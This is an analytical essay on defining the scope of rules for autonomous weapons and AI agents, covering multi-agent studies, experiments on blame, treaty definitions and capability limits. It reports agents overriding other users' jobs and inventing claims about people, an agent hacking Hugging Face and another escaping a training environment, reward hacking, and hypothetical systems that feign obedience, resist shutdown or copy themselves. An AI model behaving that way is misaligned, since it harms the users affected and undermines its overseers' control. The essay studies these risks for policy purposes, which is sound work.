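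With the computing budget, silent teams reached only 7 per cent. Larger teams also acted less, with the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything falling from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it placed the order before the message reached its working context. Some of the nine requests that concerned safety, such as eating early because of medication, failed this way.

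Not all of these agents were simply obedient. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without asking about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. In the group bookings, most team runs included at least one edit that overrode another user's request, and over half of the Claude runs included an invented claim about somebody. An agent that invents a claim may be departing from what its own user intends, but one that cancels another user's job to make room for its user's job is acting on its user's behalf. Runs with such interference usually scored higher for the group. Paliskara and colleagues do not claim that the overrides or inventions caused the poor results in the bookings.

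A routing experiment offers a purer case. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that language-model agents given the same warning kept avoiding a road, which left all of them worse off. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged journeys of under an hour, and no agent did. Two other families of models showed the same tendency less strongly. Avoiding a road after a warning is sensible for one driver but wasteful when thousands of copies of similar software reason the same way. An inspector who tested the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong.

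Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that agents with alignment training can still act in misaligned ways when they work as a team towards a common goal.

Better arrangements between the agents repaired much of the damage in *Worse Together*. In the clinic, three instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's rate. In the bookings, the researchers reran failed attempts with software that blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages. With this software, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs met the request, against 46 per cent in a plain rerun. A regulator could require such measures of the platforms where agents meet, but a law about systems that disobey would give it no reason to look there. The stakes in the simulations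 were modest, and a missed dinner request is far from a catastrophe. The same problem could matter more in markets or on battlefields, where the agents' users may be rivals and nobody can impose a coordinator.

### Whom people hold responsible

Whether people blame the user or the machine affects how easily courts, juries or parliaments will accept a rule. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a short story in which a person and an AI both contributed to hacking bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the loss and how much each was to blame.

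The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking banks. In another, the user only told it to make money, and it chose to hack banks. In the third, the AI decided by itself to seek power and hacked banks to pay for it.

| Who decided | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
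| User chose the goal and the method | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI the method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the AI for the loss much more when it chose the method, but whether it also chose its own goal made no significant difference. They seem to have cared about who decided to break the law rather than whether the machine had what scholars call goal autonomy. But the user who only asked for money meant no harm, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the AI's freedom from the effect of the user's innocence. It also doesn't show how people would judge a gang leader who deliberately gives a vague order, relies on the agent to find an illegal way to carry it out, and would benefit from being mistaken for the innocent user.

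Another experiment reversed the roles, so that the AI ordered the hacking and a person carried it out. Participants rated the person as the greater cause, at about 84, compared with 56 for the AI. So when both had broken the rules, participants saw the human as the greater cause, whether the human gave the order or followed it.

Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to the story. When the developer had released the system despite tests showing that it could attack banks, participants rated the developer as nearly as much a cause as the malicious user, and the difference was not significant. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user more than those of the AI. The stories were invented, and a court would weigh evidence that they leave out, but the answers suggest that people would accept duties on those who supply obedient systems as well as on those who misuse them.

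### Why departure might still deserve priority

The table supports one argument for concentrating on misaligned systems. When a machine obeys, people readily blame the human who gave the order, and the law can threaten that person beforehand and punish them afterwards. But if a machine departs from everyone's goals, people put much of the blame on the software, which no court can imprison or fine.

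A second argument is that an obedient agent stops when its user calls it off or loses access. Anthropic, for example, disrupted the spying campaign by closing the accounts behind it. People might be unable to stop a system that resisted shutdown or copied itself elsewhere, and if it were capable enough, no later trial or reform could undo the harm. That possibility justifies special precautions against loss of control even if attacks ordered by people are far more common.

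Whether a system follows human goals is an imperfect guide to whether anyone can be held responsible for the harm it does. There may still be someone to sue when a system departs from those goals. An OpenAI agent hacked the software platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, apparently without aiming at specific targets, as Otto notes, and California has since sued the company over its agents' hacking that summer. The people responsible for an obedient system's harm are often out of reach. Google didn't name the group or state behind the fully automated attack, Anthropic could ban the Chinese hackers but not arrest them, and the leader of a successful coup would control the courts. In the cases of the crowded clinic and the avoided road, there may be no guilty person.

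Closing accounts has limits too. The system that Google described ran partly on language models hosted on the hackers' own machines, where no company can cut off access. A coup might also be as hard to reverse as an AI's escape, since the coup's leader would no longer need the cooperation of people who might change their minds.

Misalignment and human misuse can also combine. On its own, a misaligned, power-seeking system would have to acquire weapons, money and access while people were watching for it. A person plotting to seize power who trusted the system would give it all of these, remove the officials who might have noticed a problem, and order it to let nobody interfere. The system would look obedient until it turned on the plotter.

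## The argument tested premise by premise

The case against definitions that require goal departure comes down to a short argument:

1. A rule binds only the systems that its scope term covers.
2. Some scope terms cover only systems that depart from human goals.
3. Some capable systems act without human intervention and don't depart from those goals.
4. Those systems can do the harm that the rule exists to prevent.
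5. A rule with such a scope term therefore misses its purpose.

The conclusion depends on the rule's purpose. If states want to protect people from weapons that nobody supervises, an obedient weapon can do the harm they have in mind. If they only want to stop weapons from escaping their commanders' control, premise 4 is false, because an obedient weapon doesn't escape it. A defender of the narrow scope term can therefore reply that the rule was only about loss of control. That reply works only if the rule contains no other duties, and the invented three-article agreement does contain others.

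The conclusion also concerns only one rule. Showing that obedient systems go unregulated would require the further premise that no other law covers them, which is false.

### Other law still applies

An obedient drone that falls outside a treaty on autonomous weapons is still a weapon, so the law of war and its weapons reviews still apply. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so it owes reparation for an unlawful strike whether a pilot or a drone carried it out. Criminal law covers the commander who orders an attack on a hospital and the gang that orders a software agent to encrypt the hospital's records. Product liability lets victims sue the maker of a defective machine.

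According to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), Australia gave the GGE two papers arguing that the existing law of war is enough to regulate "current and envisaged weapon systems". Australian reviewers compare a weapon's normal or expected use with the rules on lawful weapons. This is easier for an obedient drone than for one that learns, because a fixed target list makes the normal use clear. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that the United States also reviews weapons, though it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and that a reviewer who finds a fault can prescribe corrections that would let the weapon pass later.

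Of these laws, criminal law suits obedient systems well, because an order is good evidence of what the person who gave it intended. Product liability is a poor fit, since a drone that did what its user ordered usually has no defect. Product liability would be more useful against the maker of the list-changing drone.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses a report that makes a related point about software agents. Legal doctrine traces harm to a principal who has obligations and whom victims can pursue. The hard cases arise when an agent has no such principal, for instance because it has outlived the person it worked for or become detached from them. This is a good reason to treat departure from human goals as the new problem and leave obedient systems to existing law.

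Critics of that division reply that the old law leaves gaps in responsibility. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for an agent or a machine depends on whether the user could foresee the risk and what precautions they took. A firm that uses AI may not know of a risk that the developer built in, because companies along the supply chain keep such knowledge confidential or don't have it themselves. However, they are writing about AI that does something its user neither wanted nor expected, so the gap they describe is mostly in the law on departures from human goals.

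Obedient weapons also leave a gap in responsibility, though a smaller one. Suppose the obedient drone finds a radar of the right type beside a clinic and destroys both. It followed its order, but the commander never meant to hit a clinic, and a prosecutor would have to show what the commander knew about a place nobody had looked at. According to the Lieber Institute article, responsibility is likely to be harder to establish in such cases, where a weapon has a lot of autonomy and people are involved only in some "appropriate" way.

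The content of the law is unsettled here too. In *Agenda item 5(a)*, a 2020 statement to the GGE, the United States asked when a decision-maker may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective, and what should inform a proportionality assessment for weapons that select their own targets. It considered these questions open, although it thought existing law provided the framework.

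A second complaint is that the law comes too late. Trials and reparations follow the harm, although the prospect of them may deter some people. Weapons reviews come before the harm, but each state reviews its own weapons and publishes little. The Lieber Institute article lists the ICRC, UN fact-finding missions and the International Criminal Court as the outside checks and describes them as limited.

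According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, Russia wanted to leave the forms and methods of human control to each state, while Austria warned that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. Austria has the better argument. Existing law prohibits the obedient drone from attacking a hospital, but it doesn't specify how many hours the drone may search for radars on its own. One state might fit a timer and another might not, and both could claim to comply. Obedient weapons are therefore regulated, but each government decides some of the most important questions for itself.

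### How many definitions require departure?

Premise 2, that some scope terms cover only systems that depart from human goals, is barely true. The table shows which of the five test cases each official text covers and what role departure plays in that text.

| Text | Landmine | Radar-hunting munition | Swarm with commander's intent | Drone that learns in flight | Software agent | Role of departure |
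|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | A similar trait, evolution, is a condition of scope |
| China, 2022 | Doubtful | In | In | In, but not banned | Out | Evolution is a condition of the ban only |
| UK, 2011 and 2017 | Out | Out | In, if it really understands the order | Out | Out | None |
| Germany, 2018 | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | Not required: the test is learning and self-awareness |
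| France, 2021 | Probably out | In, unless "automated" includes fixed software | In | In, and banned | Out | Condition of the ban only |
| France, Germany and five others, 2024 | Probably out | In | In | In, and banned | Out | One of four grounds for a ban |
| United States, 2023 | Out | In | In | In | Out | Users must minimise it |
| UN experts, 2026 | Doubtful | In | In | In | Out | A recommended safeguard addresses it |
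| California's SB 53 | Out | Out | Only if a frontier model runs it | Only if a frontier model runs it | In, if its model is large enough | One of several triggers for duties |
| EU AI Act | Out | Out | Out | Out | In | One of several risks to assess |

Only China's 2018 list and the advisory opinion of France's Defence Ethics Committee made anything like departure from human goals a condition of scope. The other texts either prohibit building systems that depart from those goals, require users and developers to guard against departure, or don't use the concept at all.

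This weakens the argument as a description of current rules, but there are two reasons not to dismiss it. The first is that if states agree only on a ban, the ban's conditions also determine which systems the agreement covers. If negotiators adopted China's proposed ban of 2022 and left everything else to national measures, the new instrument itself would contain no rules for the obedient drone.

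Premise 2 is also narrower than it needs to be. The old British and German tests didn't require disobedience, but they still excluded obedient drones. The argument works equally well against any condition that demands much more than acting unaided, whether that is disobedience, understanding or self-awareness, because any such condition will exempt capable weapons.

### Lundgren and Wood on definitions that cover too much

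Premises 3 and 4 are hard to deny. The obedient drone acts unaided and follows its orders, and the hackers behind the 2025 spying campaign used an AI that mostly did as they asked. The more serious objection is to what would replace the departure requirement, since a definition that covers everything able to act unaided may be too broad for any useful rule.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, make this objection in detail, though they also reject narrow definitions. They treat definitions as tools: a geneticist and a hunter need different definitions of a yellow Labrador, and both can be good. They look for a *base definition* on which people can build more specific ones. It should be accurate, useful, neutral, and acceptable to specialists and non-specialists. A neutral definition doesn't settle later debates in advance, guarantee that the thing it defines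 doesn't exist yet, or tie a technology to one use.

The United States, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch define an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets unaided. Lundgren and Wood call this the *standard view* and raise three objections to it.

The first problem is that the definition doesn't exclude living things. During the Second World War, the American military studied dropping bats with small incendiary bombs attached. Armies still use assault dogs, and a human soldier also selects and engages targets. No court would classify a soldier as an autonomous weapon, but adding the word "machine-based" to the definition would exclude living things explicitly.

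They also object to the word "can". A drone whose recognition software has crashed can't select anything, so on a strict reading it stops being an autonomous weapon until someone repairs it.

Their main complaint is that the standard view is too broad. It covers radar-seeking missiles, missile-defence guns and perhaps landmines, and even a propaganda chatbot that picks people online and "engages" them with messages. They also find the GGE's 2026 wording too broad. It refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which even a purely defensive system can do, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill someone on the ground.

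The *demanding view* adds conditions. Lundgren and Wood share the objection that the old British definition renounced only imaginary weapons, and report that the 2022 air doctrine softened it but still stated that the UK had no armed autonomous aircraft and no intention of developing them. Most of their criticism, though, is of Taddeo and Blanchard's five-part definition. They find it too long to be practical, and object to several of its terms:

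- "Artificial agent" might include a human clone. If agency implies being able to take responsibility, it includes no machine that exists.
- "Kinetic force" against a "physical entity" leaves out jamming and cyberattacks, which matter a great deal in drone warfare.
- "Deployed with the purpose of" exerting force makes a weapon's status depend on the mission. A missile-armed drone would stop being an autonomous weapon on a reconnaissance flight, and a self-driving car would become one if an insurgent rammed a gate with it.

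The objection about purpose is good, and the GGE's chair made much the same point when he rejected tests of design intent. The objection about clones does not merit negotiators' attention.

Their last charge is that the definition isn't neutral. They argue that a weapon that can change its own internal states, and perhaps its programming, would be "fundamentally illegal" to deploy, and that anyone who accepts the definition has therefore already accepted a ban. This criticism of Taddeo and Blanchard seems mistaken, since even a drone with fixed software changes its internal state, and Taddeo and Blanchard's definition makes the ability to change its rules optional. The charge is much fairer against definitions that *require* learning, such as Germany's and China's, both from 2018.

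### The base definition and its modules

Lundgren and Wood's base definition is close to the standard view. They define an autonomous weapon as a machine-based weapon system that, once activated and if working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Both the obedient drone and the list-changing drone fit this definition.

They also define autonomous systems in general as machines that find and carry out processes that further a "goal, task, or mission set by a human deployer". This reverses the goal-departure test by making service to a human's goal part of what autonomy means. Much like the New York bill that mentioned "human-defined objectives", this definition, read literally, might even exclude a machine that pursues only its own goals. The definition for weapons avoids the problem because it doesn't contain the phrase about a human deployer.

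The words "if properly functioning" create a different loophole. Lundgren and Wood want to look at a system's architecture and intended functions, and by a proper function they mean one the designer intended. An army could then argue that a drone's autonomous mode is not one of its proper functions. The GGE closed this loophole by choosing the words "is capable of". A drafter could deal with broken weapons more safely by covering any weapon that has the capability or would have it after repair.

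To the base definition, users add *modules* for whatever they want to discuss or regulate. Four are central:

- how autonomous the system is, and whether it can change its own programming or goals;
- which functions are autonomous, from finding a target to assessing the damage afterwards;
- whether its makers designed it to be lethal;
- whether it targets people or equipment.

Six narrower ones cover movement and the difference between attack and defence, swarming, explosive force, electronic warfare, cyberattacks and information warfare.

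The modules address the complaint about breadth, since a rule for autonomous weapons that target people needn't cover a Phalanx gun. But the scheme doesn't specify where in a rule a module should go. "Able to change its own goals" is a module, and a negotiator could follow Lundgren and Wood's method faithfully, put that module in the scope term, and end up with the definition criticized in the numbered argument.

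### Would a ban on weapons that rewrite themselves add anything?

Lundgren and Wood say that weapons able to learn in use would probably be illegal to use, and are "thus worth pre-emptively banning". The first claim weakens the second. If nobody could lawfully field such weapons, a treaty that banned only them would forbid what the law already forbids. It would leave all other weapons as they were, so a state could sign it without giving up anything.

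Whether this premise is right depends on how far existing law goes. The argument relies on two articles of Additional Protocol I, but Article 36 supports it less than implied. Article 36 only requires a state to determine whether a weapon's use would be lawful. It doesn't outlaw every weapon that someone might use unlawfully, which would include ordinary bombs.

Article 51 is more helpful to them. It prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. How it applies depends on what the weapon learns, as three versions of a drone show:

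- One learns to correct its steering for a worn propeller. It has changed its own behaviour, but its targets are the same, and Article 51 gives no reason to forbid it.
- One may add new types of air-defence radar to its list, but only over open sea and for one hour. Its commander can limit the effects fairly well, and lawyers could disagree about whether that is enough.
- One adds anything that moves, anywhere it can reach. Using it would almost certainly be unlawful already.

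In their strongest wording, Lundgren and Wood would condemn all three. Their more cautious wording, that such weapons "likely would be illegal", is easier to defend. A ban would therefore add most in the disputed middle case, where it would settle what lawyers would otherwise argue about.

A treaty could also stop a company from developing or exporting the third drone, which Article 51 doesn't do because it concerns attacks. It could bind states that have not joined the protocol, if they accepted the treaty. And a ban would set the same rule for everyone, while reviewers in different countries may reach different answers about the same drone.

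Restating the law has some value, but the ICRC didn't consider it enough. In its August 2026 paper, it described the draft's ban on weapons with unpredictable effects as a way to put the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks into practice, and asked for new prohibitions so that the text would not "merely restate" the law.

Existing law already prohibits the drone that attacks everything far more clearly than it prohibits the obedient drone with no timer. Anyone who wants to ban weapons that rewrite themselves but leave obedient ones to existing law must therefore explain why the clearer case needs a treaty and the doubtful one does not. The usual answers are that states judge their own weapons, that some have not joined the protocol, and that the law has few rules on development and export, but all of these apply to obedient weapons too.

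A defender of the narrow ban needs a reason that applies only to systems that depart from human goals. The most likely one is that a system that escapes control may do harm that nobody can stop or undo. This reason is strong for a frontier model that could copy itself to other computers, but weaker for a drone with one warhead and an hour of fuel.

### A separate duty, or graded tiers

Rules can cover obedient systems by using a broad term to define their scope and addressing departure from human goals in a separate duty, as the American directive and the UN experts do. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes software that could help armed forces carry out such a duty. A lock blocks any attack outside the mission plan, and a log records who authorised each attack and under what instrument.

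The lock would stop the list-changing drone, but it would not stop the obedient drone from bombing a hospital that was in the plan. In that case, the log would show which officer had authorised the bombing. If a rule covered only departures, regulators would have a reason to require the lock but hardly any reason to require the log.

This approach has a political weakness, because states that accept a wide scope tend to insist on light duties, as they did in Geneva in September. It also treats very different weapons alike unless the drafters add exceptions.

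Graded tiers deal with that by attaching stricter duties to more dangerous weapons. Lundgren and Wood's modules are useful here, so long as the base definition alone decides the scope. A treaty might, for instance, arrange them like this, with the strictest applicable tier governing each weapon:

- *Ban:* weapons that target people, and weapons that can change their own target list without approval.
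- *Tests, records and limits on time and area:* all other autonomous weapons.
- *Tests and records only:* weapons mounted on a ship or base that fire only at incoming missiles.

The treaty bans the list-changing drone, requires the obedient drone to carry something like a timer, and lets Phalanx keep its automatic mode. It exempts no weapon for being obedient. But manufacturers can dispute every boundary, such as whether a launcher on a slow truck counts as a base. Lundgren and Wood hope that the parties will be open about the political aims behind the definitions they prefer. That is optimistic in a forum where one objection can stop a decision and every military power has weapons to protect.

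Drafters also have to choose whether to risk covering too much or too little. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face this choice in a proposal to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they narrow it somewhat to allow for safety work and outside access. They would still rather include some harmless activity than miss activity that speeds up AI, because they expect companies to relabel their work to escape the limit.

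The same reasoning counts against regulating only systems that depart from human goals. A scope that narrow can leave some harmful systems unregulated, whereas a broad one requires paperwork for some harmless systems. A model that recognises tests can also look more obedient than it is.

### Limits on capability

A more radical remedy is to limit how capable AI systems may become, regardless of how they use their capabilities. *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI on 30 November 2026, proposes this for *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. OpenAI wants to keep building smarter AI, but argues that preserving human control is a reason to limit superintelligence's capabilities relative to people's.

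The two principles are that there should be limits that loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. The company wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

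Such a limit would apply to both obedient and disobedient models. Whether a model departs from human goals matters only at the next stage, when a developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate. Monitoring would also help against some obedient models, since a record of what a model does can reveal what its users asked for. It would help less if the company doing the monitoring were giving the harmful orders, as in the scenarios in which a developer's own staff stage a coup.

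Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit would be set, who would check compliance or what would happen if someone broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh on a proposal for talks between competitors, but the document does in effect set no limits until somebody supplies a number.

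The number would have to come from a measurement, and OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, following an article by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next in a text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice between eight equally likely words. Lower is better, and OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

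Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that developers measure it during *pretraining*, when models learn to predict text, so it doesn't reflect anything they learn later through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards them for good results at tasks such as coding.

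oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the reply, gives figures that show how much this matters. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. The OpenAI models differed even more.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
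| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Pachocki's proposal mentioned loss together with other measurements, so this objection applies only to using loss by itself.

The other drawbacks, as oaoage summarises them, concern how companies would respond. They could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the evaluation. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. The boat-racing program learned to circle a lagoon for points through reinforcement learning. A limit that ignores whether models obey might therefore encourage training that sometimes teaches them to pursue the score instead of the goal.

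Measuring capability is hard. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale like a thermometer's, on which each extra unit means the same increase. A simple cap doesn't need such a scale, because it only has to rank models by danger. Loss gets even that ranking wrong when it places GPT-4.5 above o3. OpenAI's principle needs more than a ranking, because it refers to how far AI exceeds people. The evaluators at METR report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

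Kaplan would combine several measures, which the summary lists as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A perfectly obedient model could score highly on all three, so a limit based on them would not exempt it. The combination would also be harder to manipulate than loss alone, though companies would have to agree on how to weight each measure.

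Limits of this kind suit frontier models but do almost nothing to restrict weapons, because a drone needs very little intelligence to find a radar and crash into it, and a landmine needs none.
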